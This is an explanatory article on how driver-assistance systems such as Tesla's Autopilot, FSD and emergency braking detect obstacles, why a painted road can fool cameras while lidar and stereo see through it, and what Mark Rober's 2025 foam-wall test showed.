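# How driver-assistance systems respond to painted walls and other unusual obstacles

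## What driver-assistance systems do and how they sense obstacles

A driver-assistance system is software that steers, brakes or accelerates a car while a human driver stays responsible for it. The simplest systems hold a set speed and keep a distance from the vehicle in front. The most capable ones on sale attempt whole journeys, including city streets and junctions, while the driver watches. All of them depend on sensors, mainly cameras, and the more capable ones also depend on software trained on recordings of driving.

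No set of recordings includes every object that can end up in a lane, so engineers, regulators and many amateurs have tested how these systems respond to unusual ones. The best-known test object is the painted wall, an upright surface across the lane that shows a picture of the road behind it. In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober filmed a Tesla driving through one made of foam, as Popular Science reported in *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*. Other testers have used logs, chairs, dummy animals and projected images. Test results are hard to interpret without knowing which software was in control and what its sensors could measure.

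### Level 2 and the duty to supervise

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 1, the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2, it does both at once, but the human is still the driver. According to the chart of the levels in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, users of Level 2 features "must constantly supervise" them and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. From Level 3 up, the person behind the wheel is not the driver while the feature is running, though at Level 3 that person must still take over on request.

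SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) makes two points that matter when interpreting a test. First, a level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car. The same vehicle is at Level 1 under adaptive cruise control and at Level 2 when automatic steering is also on. Second, the levels describe the roles of the driver and the system, not how well they perform them, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver.

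A Level 2 car that hits a wall may still be operating as specified, because the design relies on a human to brake. A test in which the driver deliberately does nothing measures the software without its intended supervision. This is worth measuring, but it doesn't show how often such cars crash with attentive drivers.

### Emergency braking, Autopilot and FSD (Supervised)

Three different pieces of Tesla software can stop a car in front of an obstacle, and public discussion often runs them together.

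Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate function that brakes by itself when a collision seems imminent, even when the human is doing all the driving. SAE leaves it out of its classification of driving automation because it does not take over any part of the driving for a sustained period. According to the *Collision Avoidance Assist* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, Tesla's AEB operates between about 5 and 200 km/h and serves to reduce the severity of an impact, but is "not designed to avoid a collision". It stops braking if the driver turns the wheel sharply, presses and releases the brake pedal or accelerates hard, or if the software no longer detects the obstacle.

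Autopilot is Tesla's older and simpler Level 2 system. It combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which matches the speed of the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car centred in its lane. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* describes the cruise control as a feature for comfort and convenience, not for avoiding collisions, and says Autosteer is only for controlled-access highways. It also says that Autosteer in some cases "may not stop for objects that are completely blocking the driving lane". A wall across the road is such an object, so this warning covers the failure that Rober filmed.

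Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is the more capable Level 2 system. According to the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's manual, it can be used on any type of road. It turns at junctions, changes lanes without asking for confirmation and steers around a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. The driver must be ready to take over at all times, and a cabin camera monitors whether they are paying attention.

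A test report therefore has to specify which of these systems was active. If a car on FSD (Supervised) stops short of a wall, the driving software may have planned the stop, or AEB may have braked at the last moment. In principle, the two cases can be distinguished because an AEB event switches FSD (Supervised) off. If a car fails to stop, the driver may have cancelled emergency braking by accelerating hard. Results from Autopilot do not carry over to FSD (Supervised), which is different software. A careful report also gives the software version, which Tesla changes through over-the-air updates, and the generation of the onboard computer and cameras (HW3 or the newer HW4, also called AI4).

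The names of these systems have caused confusion. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle regulator ruled that Tesla's use of the word "Autopilot" was misleading, and Tesla then dropped the word from its marketing in the state (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada (Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026). New cars there come with only the cruise control, and buyers who want automatic steering must pay for FSD (Supervised) (Electrek, *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription*, 2026). In Europe the basic package is still called Autopilot (Centrum.cz, *Tesla v Evropě ustoupila Berlínu a škrtla „Full Self-Driving“*, 2026).

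Tesla also changed the names shown on its cars' screens. The February release notes, copied in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9* (2026), list "Navigate on Autosteer" in place of "Navigate on Autopilot" and "AI Computer" in place of "FSD Computer", with a note that the features behave as before. The FSD v14.3 update then replaced "Autopilot" with "Self-Driving" in the interface, according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*.

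Tesla had renamed FSD (Supervised) "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China by May 2026 (Electrek, *Tesla now calls FSD ‘Tesla Assisted Driving’ in China*, 2026). It made the same change in Europe in October, after Germany's transport ministry objected that the system does not take over the full driving task (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026). Tesla still sells it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States. The system is still Level 2 under either name, and the older names are more useful for telling the products apart in tests from 2025.

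### What a camera, a radar and a lidar measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of light from each direction. It captures lane markings, brake lights and the text on signs, which the other two sensors capture poorly or not at all. It does not record distance, so a small object nearby and a large one far away can take up the same area of the image. Software has to work out the distance from perspective, familiar sizes, overlapping cameras or the way the image changes as the car moves. Darkness, glare and fog degrade the image.

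A radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance, and the shift in its frequency gives the closing speed directly, without any need to recognise the object. Radio waves pass through fog and rain with little loss. However, a conventional car radar has coarse resolution and may not separate a stopped car from a sign or a bridge just above it, so designers have often given little weight to echoes from stationary things. The strength of an echo also depends on the material, ranging from strong for metal to almost nothing for plastic foam.

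A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A pulse returning after 267 billionths of a second has travelled 80 metres, so the surface that reflected it is 40 metres away. Pulses sent in many directions produce a cloud of points that traces the shape of the surroundings. An image painted on a surface has little effect on this measurement, so a wall painted with a road still appears as a flat sheet of points. Heavy rain and fog do affect it, because they scatter the light.

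Carmakers disagree over how many of these sensors a car needs. Tesla once used radar, and an older edition of its *Collision Avoidance Assist* describes AEB as measuring distance with both the forward camera and a radar. According to dpa's *Tesla benennt nach Kritik Assistenzsystem in Europa um* (2026), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, now insists on cameras alone, while the robotaxi operator Waymo also uses radar and lidar. Critics of the camera-only approach point to poor visibility and low sun. The experts Popular Science interviewed did not rule out that a system based mainly on cameras could work, but one of them, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco, said that lidar measures how an object is moving, while a camera system has to estimate it.

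### From sensor to brake

To respond to an obstacle, a driver-assistance system must detect it, estimate its distance and closing speed, choose an action, and carry that action out. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes this sequence for emergency braking in its rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The sensors supply the object's distance and speed. If these indicate that a collision may be imminent, the system warns the driver. It applies the brakes if the driver does not respond, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently. The rule requires systems to respond to vehicles ahead and to pedestrians, but it contains no tests with walls, logs or chairs.

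The time to contact is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. At 40 mph, the speed in Rober's test, a car covers about 18 metres per second, so it would reach a wall 40 metres ahead in 2.2 seconds. A hard stop on a dry road, at a deceleration *a* of roughly 8 metres per second squared, takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, or about 20 metres. The car covers the other 20 metres in a little over one second, and the system must start braking hard within that time to avoid the wall. At 80 mph the stopping distance is four times as long, about 80 metres, so a system that first detects the wall at 40 metres can only reduce the speed of the impact.

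Each step depends on the ones before it, so if the software never detects the wall, good brakes and a cautious braking rule make no difference.

How easily an outsider can tell which step failed depends on the system's design. In a modular design, one program finds and labels objects, another tracks their positions and speeds, and a third plans a path. Engineers can inspect what each program passes to the next, but information about an obstacle can be lost between them. A detector trained to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians may have no label for an overturned chair, so the planner receives data showing an empty road. Designers can reduce this risk by adding a module that marks occupied space without having to identify the object.

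The alternative is to train one network that takes in camera images and outputs either a path or steering and speed. Tesla presented FSD v12 as a system of this type for city streets. Such a network may brake for an obstacle it has no category for, because human drivers in the training recordings braked in scenes that looked similar. If it fails to brake, there is no labelled intermediate result to examine. In practice, the two designs differ less than this suggests, because engineers can train a single network to also produce a map of objects, and AEB can remain separate in either design.

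Many tests are published as videos, in which testers often film the car's touchscreen, which shows the vehicles and people around the car. Tesla states in its manual that the display may not represent everything FSD (Supervised) takes into account. A wall missing from the screen is therefore at best weak evidence that the driving network did not register it, though viewers take it as proof. The car's behavior is much better evidence.

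### Unusual obstacles and the two errors

An out-of-distribution obstacle is an object or arrangement unlike those in the system's training data. A fallen tree may be out of distribution for one system but not for another, and a painted wall stops being out of distribution for any system whose makers add painted walls to the training data. Companies mostly keep this data private, so testers have to guess which obstacles are out of distribution. If a later software version stops for a painted wall, it may have become better at detecting obstacles in general, or only at detecting painted walls.

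The obstacles in the published tests fall into three kinds:

- **Real obstacles disguised as free road.** The painted wall is the main example. The object is large and solid, but its surface gives a camera the image of an open lane.
- **Real obstacles of unfamiliar shape.** A log, a chair or an animal in the lane does not imitate anything. The difficulty is that the software may have seen few or none like it.
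- **Pictures that look like obstacles but are not.** A pedestrian projected onto the asphalt or printed on a poster may resemble the training data closely. What is unusual is that nothing solid is there.

A driver-assistance system should stop for a painted wall or a log, or steer around it, but should drive on when it meets a projected image of a pedestrian. It can therefore err by missing an obstacle or by braking for something that is not one. The second error is called false alarm braking or, more popularly, phantom braking.

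Tesla warns in its manual of both missed obstacles and false detections. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control may fail to detect objects, and above 80 km/h it may not brake when the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals a stationary one. It may also slow down for objects that "do not exist". Chesterton (2025), in *'For your safety we strongly advise against it'*, reported complaints from Australian owners about this phantom braking, and a warning from Tesla that tunnels are a "known-limitation" of the feature.

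For a given set of sensors and a given network, making the system brake on weaker evidence catches more obstacles but also causes more false alarms. Ordinary driving gives engineers a reason to require stronger evidence. Suppose a car passes 15,000 shadows, overhead signs and reflections in a year, and its software mistakes one in a thousand for an obstacle. The car would then brake needlessly fifteen times a year, each time risking a collision from behind, whereas hardly any driver will ever encounter a painted wall. Better sensors or better training can reduce both missed obstacles and false alarms.

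A test that always places a real obstacle in the lane measures how often a car fails to brake, but not how often it brakes unnecessarily. A car that braked at random intervals would therefore score fairly well. To establish that a car stopped because of the wall, testers also need to run it over the same stretch of road without the wall.

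## Why a picture of a road can hide a wall from a camera

A camera does not record distance, so a flat picture can produce the same image as a three-dimensional scene, but only from one viewpoint. Once the car moves, the image of the wall starts to differ from what the real road would produce. How easily a system can detect the wall depends on how large this difference is when the car has to start braking and on whether the software measures it.

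### The geometry of the picture

Suppose a wall carries a picture that matches the road behind it when seen from a distance *D*₀. A point in the real scene, at distance *Z* from that viewpoint and *X* to one side of the car's path, appears *fX*/*Z* from the centre of the image in a camera with focal length *f*. The matching point in the picture lies where the line of sight crosses the wall, *XD*₀/*Z* to the side. Seen from *D*₀, it also appears at *fX*/*Z*, so the two images agree.

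Now the car advances by *s*. The real point would appear at *fX*/(*Z* − *s*). The painted point is on the wall, which is *D*₀ − *s* away, so it appears at *fXD*₀/(*Z*(*D*₀ − *s*)). Dividing the second expression by the first gives the factor by which the painted point lies too far from the centre:

*D*₀(*Z* − *s*) / (*Z*(*D*₀ − *s*))

The same factor applies to sizes, so a painted tree looks larger than the real tree would. The table uses *D*₀ = 50 metres as an illustrative value, not a test measurement.

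| Distance left to the wall | Advance *s* | Object painted as 60 m away | Object painted as 200 m away | Very distant object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 10 m | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 29 m | 21 m | 1.12 | 1.54 | 1.72 |
| 25 m | 25 m | 1.17 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 10 m | 40 m | 1.67 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

The parts of the picture that show the road just behind the wall stay accurate longest, because the distance they depict is nearly equal to the distance to the wall. Before the car reaches the matching viewpoint, painted objects look too small rather than too large. At 100 metres from the wall, an object painted as 200 metres beyond the matching viewpoint appears at 0.63 times its correct size.

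Some features of the picture stay aligned with the real scene as the car approaches the wall. On a straight, flat road, with the camera at the height for which the picture was made, painted points move outward from the vanishing point along the same lines as real points would. A painted lane edge lies along one of these lines, so it stays joined to the real lane edge all the way to the wall. The painted horizon also stays level with the real one. Software that only looks for lane edges therefore detects a consistent lane throughout the approach. The mismatch is in the painted trees, vehicles and gaps between dashed markings, which move outward faster than real ones would.

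### The distance needed to stop

A hard stop from 40 mph (17.9 m/s) takes about 20 metres, but the software and the brakes also need time to respond. A delay of half a second adds 9 metres, so the car must detect the wall at least 29 metres away. At that point, an object painted to look 200 metres away appears 1.54 times as large as the real one would. This cue is therefore available in time for the car to stop, but the system may not use it.

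The system has to detect the mismatch between the picture and the real scene from something it can measure, such as the rate at which the image changes. It cannot compare the two directly, because the wall covers the real scene and the camera never records how large things in it should look.

A braking rule that waits too long would waste even a clear signal. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026), a proposal for measuring distance from the known size of licence plates, sets a caution level at a time to contact below 2.0 seconds and a danger level below 1.0 second, and only at the danger level may emergency braking begin. At 40 mph, a wall one second away is 18 metres away. With the same half-second delay and the same braking, the car would hit it at about 30 mph. (A wall also has no licence plate, so this particular method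 would have nothing to measure.)

### Expansion and time to contact

As a car approaches a flat wall, everything on the wall grows in the image at the same relative rate. If a feature has width *w* in the image, the time to contact is *w* divided by the rate at which *w* increases. This calculation doesn't require knowing the distance, the speed, or what the feature depicts.

At 40 mph and 29 metres from the wall, every painted point gives a time to contact of 1.6 seconds. In the real scene, the times would vary with depth. A tree 179 metres away would give 10 seconds, so the painted tree grows in the image about six times as fast as the real one would. Even at the matching viewpoint, where a single frame cannot distinguish the picture from the road, the painted tree grows four times as fast as it should, so two frames contain information that one does not.

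Horn, Fang and Masaki, in *Time to Contact Relative to a Planar Surface* (2007), showed how to compute the time until a camera reaches a surface directly from changes in brightness across the image, without recognising objects, tracking features or calibrating the camera. In one test, they magnified a single photograph step by step, which is very close to what a camera records as it approaches a painted wall. The estimates were too long by up to 20% when contact was far off and by less than 10% when it was nearer. They also tried the method on video from a car in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The results agreed with estimates made by eye, but they had no exact measurements to compare against.

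The main difficulty is that the image changes little between frames. Horn and colleagues point out that when contact is 100 frames away, a feature 100 pixels wide grows by only one pixel per frame, so estimating the time to contact within 10% requires measuring that growth to a tenth of a pixel. Small camera rotations, which are hard to avoid on a moving car, also shift the image. The painted wall is an easier case by the time it matters. At 30 frames per second, a wall 29 metres away is 49 frames from contact, so a feature of the same width grows by about two pixels per frame. Averaging over several frames also reduces the noise.

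Early camera systems measured expansion only on vehicles. In *Forward collision warning with a single camera* (2004), Dagan, Mano and colleagues computed the time to contact from the size and position of vehicles in the image. *Development of a Camera-Based Forward Collision Alert System* describes a similar sequence, in which the software detects a vehicle, tracks it and then measures how its size in the image changes. If the detector finds no vehicle, the software has nothing to track or measure, even if a wall is growing quickly in the image.

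Engineers at Mobileye, a supplier of camera-based driver assistance, found a way around this. Rosenbaum, Gurman and Stein (2016), in *Forward collision warning trap and pedestrian advanced warning system*, a patent filed in 2011, describe a method that can work without recognising the object. It monitors the patch of the image that the car is about to drive into:

1. The software divides the patch into 100 small rectangles, looks for a distinctive corner in each and tracks these points from frame to frame.
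2. It compares their movement with three models: a road surface, an upright surface, and a mixture of road below and upright surface above.
3. If the upright or mixed model fits best and the time to contact is below a threshold, it issues a warning.

Because of perspective, a road and an upright surface move differently in the camera's image as the car approaches. All points on an upright surface are at the same distance from the car, so they move down the image at a speed proportional to how far below the horizon they appear. On a road, points lower in the image are also nearer, so their speed increases with the square of their distance below the horizon. A road painted on a wall has the colours of a real road but moves in the image like any other upright surface. In the patent's worked example, a patch of metal fence grows by 8% in the image in half a second as the car approaches at 4.8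 m/s, which puts the fence about 6 seconds and 30 metres away.

The patent's drawings include warnings triggered by walls and boxes, so engineers had a suitable method more than a decade before the 2025 wall test. But a patent does not establish how well the method works on the road or which cars use it. The method also depends on points it can track. A painted wall is easier to track than a blank one because trees and dashed lines in the picture provide such points. Smooth asphalt and clear sky provide few, and a continuous lane edge helps little because it moves along its own length.

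### Edges, shadows and lighting

As the car approaches, the painted scene expands at a different rate from the real scene beside and above it, and the wall covers more and more of the background. These cues are strong if the wall is narrow and stands in the open, but weaker if it fills the space between buildings or trees, or if the real background next to its edge is plain sky.

Some depth networks, neural networks that estimate distance from images, rely most on an object's bottom edge. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019), van Dijk and de Croon studied one called MonoDepth, trained on driving scenes, by pasting cars into road images. The estimated distance changed roughly as it should when they changed only the height in the image at which a car met the ground, but it did not change at all when they changed only the car's size.

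The network needed a contrasting edge to find that contact point. It missed a refrigerator and a dog pasted onto the road, treating both as flat road surface, but detected them once van Dijk and de Croon added a dark shadow underneath. It also detected a plain black triangle. A painted wall whose lower edge blends into the asphalt lacks the contrast this network relied on. The finding covers one network and one set of training images, and van Dijk and de Croon did not know whether other networks behave the same way.

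Lighting can reveal the wall too. The shadows in the picture stay fixed while the real ones around it move with the sun. The wall casts its own shadow, and its surface may be brighter or duller than the scene around it. Wrinkles and glossy patches reflect light differently from a distant road. People often notice these differences easily, but they are hard to turn into a braking rule because ordinary roads are full of shadows, wet patches and sudden changes of brightness.

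### Stereo vision

Two cameras side by side can measure depth without any movement. A point at distance *Z* appears in slightly different places in the two images. This shift, called disparity, equals *fB*/*Z*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *B* is the distance between the cameras. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels and cameras 30 centimetres apart, a wall 29 metres away produces a shift of 15.5 pixels, while a real tree 179 metres away would produce a shift of 2.5 pixels. If the cameras are only 5 centimetres apart, the shifts fall to 2.6 and 0.4 pixels, and the difference is much harder to measure.

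Stereo performs well on flat pictures in tests. For *Stereo Anywhere* (2024), Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues built 26 scenes with flat patterns that looked like holes in walls or floors, or like transparent surfaces. Depth Anything v2, a widely used network that estimates depth from one image, had an average relative error of 53%, or 28% with a more forgiving method of scaling its output. RAFT-Stereo, which matches points between two images, had an error of 5%. It had trained only on synthetic image pairs from a general dataset, so its accuracy came from geometry rather than practice with illusions.

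Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, found a similar gap on 617 real images of paintings, printed pictures and screens. Depth Anything v2 had disparity errors of more than five pixels on 31% of pixels, compared with 3% for RAFT-Stereo. Stereo matching had trouble in their tests with glass and mirrors, where the two cameras record different reflections, but a matte printed wall is close to ideal for it.

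Both sets of scenes are much smaller than a road. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) describes the first as a limited indoor set and the second as concentrating on table-top and indoor wall scenes. Stereo error grows with the square of the distance. In the 30-centimetre example, an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 2 metres at 29 metres and about 6 metres at 50 metres. This is still precise enough to distinguish a wall from a road that continues for hundreds of metres.

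### Depth learned from images

Most camera systems cannot rely on widely spaced stereo cameras, so they depend heavily on neural networks trained to estimate depth. A depth network learns which distances usually go with which patterns in its training data. In ordinary driving footage, a grey strip that narrows towards a horizon is almost always a road going into the distance. If the training data include no walls with roads painted on them, a network that treats every such strip as a road makes no errors in training, so training does not correct it.

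Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth estimates an object's distance from the height at which it meets the ground in the image. If a car painted on a wall looks 200 metres away when the camera is 50 metres from the wall, then at 29 metres from the wall this rule would put the car at 200 × 29/50, or 116 metres, which is four times the wall's true distance. For a real, stationary car, the rule would give 179 metres. The painted car's figure is lower because its wheels move down the image faster than a real car's would as the camera approaches.

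The car's response depends on how the software obtains the closing speed. The estimated distance to the painted car is shrinking at 160 mph, four times the real car's speed. Dividing 116 metres by 160 mph gives 1.6 seconds, which is the correct time to contact with the wall. If the software instead assumes that the object is stationary and divides by the real car's 40 mph, it gets 6.5 seconds and has no reason to brake. A filter that rejects 160 mph as implausible would have the same effect. By contrast, the licence-plate proposal compares the estimated speed with the speed implied by the expansion of the image, and may fall back on the expansion when the two disagree.

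The surrounding scene also affects how a network estimates depth. Nguyen and colleagues collected 468 photographs, most of them outdoors, of pavement art, murals and large advertisements that give an impression of depth. They compared each full image with tighter crops in which the illusion took up at least 40% of the area. In one driving scene, Depth Anything v2 correctly showed the road as flat when given the whole image, but showed nonexistent obstacles when given only the patterned part. All six networks they tried made errors of this kind. These errors would cause false alarms, while a painted wall causes a missed obstacle, but in both cases the pattern determines the estimated depth, and the surroundings may or may not correct it.

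This could make a painted wall more convincing as the car gets closer, because the picture fills more of the image. The effect is limited at the distances that matter for braking. A wall 6 metres wide spans about 7 degrees of the view at 50 metres and 12 degrees at 29 metres, so a wide camera still records plenty of the real surroundings. Much less is available to a telephoto camera or to software that analyses only the lane ahead.

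A network given several video frames may not use the differences between them, even though those differences show the wall expanding and should help. If the content of each frame is enough to predict depth in nearly all the training data, training does little to make the network learn the weaker, noisier motion signal, or prefer it when the two conflict. Yao and colleagues tested two networks that take several views of a scene, Dust3R and VGGT. Both misplaced about 37% of pixels by more than five pixels, slightly worse than the best-known single-image network. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues.

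Training can prevent such a bias. The *Stereo Anywhere* network uses the output of Depth Anything v2 alongside its own stereo matching. Bartolomei and colleagues corrupted one source or the other during training so that the network learned when to disregard each. Its error on the flat illusions was 3.5%, lower than RAFT-Stereo's, even though one of its inputs was badly wrong. Similar training could also teach a network to rely on motion more than content, but published material does not show whether any carmaker does this.

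### What lidar and radar return from the wall

A lidar registers the painted wall as a flat sheet of points, like any other wall. If its pulses are 0.1 degrees apart, neighbouring points on a wall 29 metres away are 5 centimetres apart, and a wall 6 metres wide and 3 metres high returns about 7,000 points. The points from the road stop at the base of the wall, and the software can detect the obstacle without identifying it. Very dark or mirror-like surfaces return less light to the sensor, but printed vinyl or painted board normally returns enough for detection.

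Radar is less dependable here, because a foam wall reflects so little that the radar may measure its frame or whatever stands behind it.

Even a strong radar echo can get lost in processing. When a car travels at 17.9 m/s, every stationary object straight ahead approaches it at that speed, including walls, parked cars, drain covers and bridges. Software can subtract the car's own speed to identify echoes from moving objects. *SAFERad* (2025) describes this step and puts the speed resolution of most car radars at about 0.25 m/s, with an extra margin for errors in the car's own speed. After the subtraction, a wall and a bridge both have a speed of zero.

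Height would distinguish a bridge from an obstacle on the road, but many older car radars measured it poorly or not at all. A bridge 5 metres above the sensor is about 6 degrees above the horizontal at a distance of 50 metres, and about 3 degrees at 100 metres. Radars that could not resolve this angle would have made cars brake at bridges, so designers of older systems commonly discarded echoes from stationary objects, or acted on them only if a camera confirmed an obstacle. Vehicles that had been moving before they stopped were easier to recognise as obstacles, because the radar had already tracked them.

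A system that requires the camera to confirm an obstacle before braking can miss a painted wall, because the camera image shows an open road. Adding another sensor therefore helps only if the software lets that sensor trigger braking when the camera detects no obstacle. Newer radars with better vertical resolution reduce the need to discard echoes from stationary objects.

### Fog and heavy rain

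In fog, the contrast of an object falls exponentially with distance. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a camera 29 metres from a wall gets about 18% of the contrast it would have in clear air. (The picture becomes less convincing as well, since a real road would fade into grey in the distance and the painted one would not.)

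A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo from the same wall has about 3% of its clear-air strength, and droplets near the sensor also reflect light back. Unlike the camera, the lidar records when each echo arrives, so it can distinguish an early echo off nearby droplets from a later one off the wall, as long as the later echo is strong enough to detect. PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* reports that a lidar car coped with extreme fog, but the evidence is one of Rober's staged runs. How well a lidar works in fog depends on the density of the fog, the power of the laser and the software.

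Fog affects radar much less, because radar's wavelength of about 4 millimetres is hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain weakens the echoes and adds unwanted ones, although the loss over a few tens of metres is small. For cameras and lidars, water on the windscreen or sensor cover can be as harmful as the rain in the air. A droplet on the glass blurs part of every frame, and spray from other vehicles can hide the road for seconds at a time. Radar may therefore be the best sensor for measuring distance in bad weather, even though it has the poorest resolution of the three.

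### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

All of these cues are noisy. Bumps disturb the measurement of expansion, shadows look like edges, and radar picks up stray echoes. Because of this noise, the software brakes only when the evidence reaches a set threshold.

A simple model illustrates the tradeoff between missed obstacles and false alarms. Suppose the software scores each scene for signs of an obstacle. Ordinary scenes score 0 on average and painted walls score 3, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are invented, but the same tradeoff arises with other values.

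| Score required for braking | Walls missed | False alarms in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 50% | 1 in 740 |
| 4 | 84% | 1 in 32,000 |

With a threshold of 2, the system would detect most painted walls, but it would stop needlessly so often that the car would be undriveable. A threshold of 4 minimises the total number of errors because painted walls are so rare, but the system then misses most of those walls. A designer who considers a missed wall far worse than a needless stop will choose a threshold below 4, but if it is much lower, drivers will switch the system off.

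Radar engineers face this choice too, and its effects can be measured. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) presents a filter for removing spurious echoes from moving objects. It finds almost 80% of them but also wrongly flags 14% of the detections from real moving objects, even though its designers considered losing real detections much the more serious error and tuned the filter accordingly. The filter usually leaves some detections on each object, so the object does not necessarily disappear.

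A system can also reduce false alarms by waiting before it brakes. The wall's expansion in the image becomes easier to measure with every frame, and many shadows and reflections turn out to be harmless once the car is closer. But at 40 mph, the car covers 18 metres in each second of waiting. A system that brakes only when it is nearly certain will brake late, which suits a function meant to make crashes less severe but not one meant to prevent them. A maker could also have the car brake gently on weak evidence and harder as the evidence grows, so that a false alarm slows the car only slightly.

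If a second sensor is as informative as the first and its errors are independent, combining the two scores cuts the share of missed walls from 50% to 11%, with false alarms still at 1 in 740. Real errors are not fully independent, since fog degrades both camera and lidar readings. But the errors are nearly independent for a painted wall in clear weather, because the picture that misleads the camera has almost no effect on the laser. The software still has to act on the second sensor, and in simulation some learned driving models have failed to respond to a wall that their lidar could register.

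## The March 2025 painted-wall video and the dispute over it

On 15 March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer with about 65 million YouTube subscribers, published a video called "Can You Fool a Self-Driving Car?" In it, his own Tesla Model Y and a Lexus fitted with a lidar from Luminar drove towards the same obstacles at about 40 mph. The Tesla stopped in three of six tests and the Lexus in all six. In the last test the Tesla drove through a foam wall with a picture of the road on it. By the following Wednesday the video had over 20 million views, according to Popular Science.

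Viewers began to dispute the video almost at once. Some accused Rober of faking the wall test. Others accepted the footage but objected to his choice of software, the editing or Luminar's involvement.

### The six tests

All six tests used a child-sized dummy. Electrek's *Everyone’s missing the point of the Tesla Vision vs. LiDAR* lists the conditions: standing in the road, running into the road unexpectedly, fog, rain, bright lights, and standing behind the wall. In the last test the dummy was there for effect. No camera or lidar could detect it through the foam, so the wall was the only obstacle either car could sense.

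Jalopnik's *Tesla's Alleged Self-Driving Tech Defeated By YouTuber With Cartoon-Style Foam Wall* and Gizmodo's *Tesla’s Self-Driving Fails the Wile E. Coyote Test* describe the outcomes:

| Test | Tesla Model Y | Lexus with lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy standing in the road | Stopped | Stopped |
| Dummy moving out from behind another car | Stopped | Stopped |
| Dummy in fog | Hit the dummy | Stopped |
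| Dummy in heavy rain | Hit the dummy | Stopped |
| Dummy behind bright lights | Stopped | Stopped |
| Foam wall with a picture of the road | Drove through | Stopped |

Some of these results were closer than they appear in the table. According to Jalopnik, the Tesla detected the dummy behind the lights just in time, and the falling water at first hid the dummy from the Lexus's lidar. How far each car stopped from the dummy would have been a better measure than pass or fail, but neither report gives that distance.

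The fog and rain were far heavier than drivers usually meet, and Electrek thought cameras would probably have coped better in milder conditions. None of the reports gives the visibility in metres or the rate of rainfall, so the results are hard to relate to ordinary bad weather. A car at 40 mph needs about 29 metres to stop, so if fog hides the dummy until the car is closer than that, the car would have to be driving more slowly to avoid it. Brandon Smith, a critic quoted in Tesla North's *Busted* (2025), said that nobody would drive in fog they couldn't see through. His objection to the test's realism is fair, but it doesn't excuse a driver-assistance system that stays at 40 mph when its cameras can't detect what is ahead.

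The reports don't describe any runs over the same road without an obstacle, so the Lexus's perfect score doesn't rule out false alarms. They also don't mention a comparison with human drivers. Popular Science reported Rober's claim that people would notice "minor visual inconsistencies" in the picture and stop. This is plausible for an alert driver, but he could have tested it by having a few volunteers drive toward a foam wall.

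### Which system was on

Tesla's AEB works at these speeds whether or not Autopilot is on, so each run tested either AEB alone or both systems together. The press accounts don't fully establish which. Jalopnik reports that Autopilot was on for the standing and moving dummies. Gizmodo credits Autopilot with all three successful stops, which would include the one with bright lights, and Popular Science says the Tesla was on Autopilot when it had trouble in fog and rain. But George (2025) later added a note to *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* saying that Autopilot was apparently off during "portions of the test", without specifying which. None of the four accounts identifies a run with AEB alone.

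How to interpret a failure depends on which system was active. Autopilot was controlling the car's speed in the fog, whereas with automatic emergency braking (AEB) alone, Rober was controlling the speed and the car only had to brake at the last moment.

The evidence is much better for the wall test. An account on X called AI Drivr claimed that Autopilot "wasn't even turned on", and X users attached a correction to Electrek's report of the video. Rober then posted what he called the raw footage. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* describes what it shows. Rober accelerates to about 40 mph and tries to double-tap the stalk that switches Autopilot on. He misses the second tap, tries again, and Autopilot comes on. Neither Autopilot nor AEB then brakes for the wall. The images in which Autopilot appears to be off come from the last fraction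 of a second before impact. The correction later disappeared from Electrek's post.

### Autopilot, FSD and the title

A more serious objection was that Rober had tested Autopilot, the older of Tesla's two systems. Smith told his followers on X that FSD "would have likely performed much better". In *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird*, an article for The Verge, Hawkins (2025) replied that FSD relies on the same cameras. Hawkins argued that if Rober wanted to compare cameras with lidar, it made little sense to criticise him for using Autopilot, and that FSD could have made the same error.

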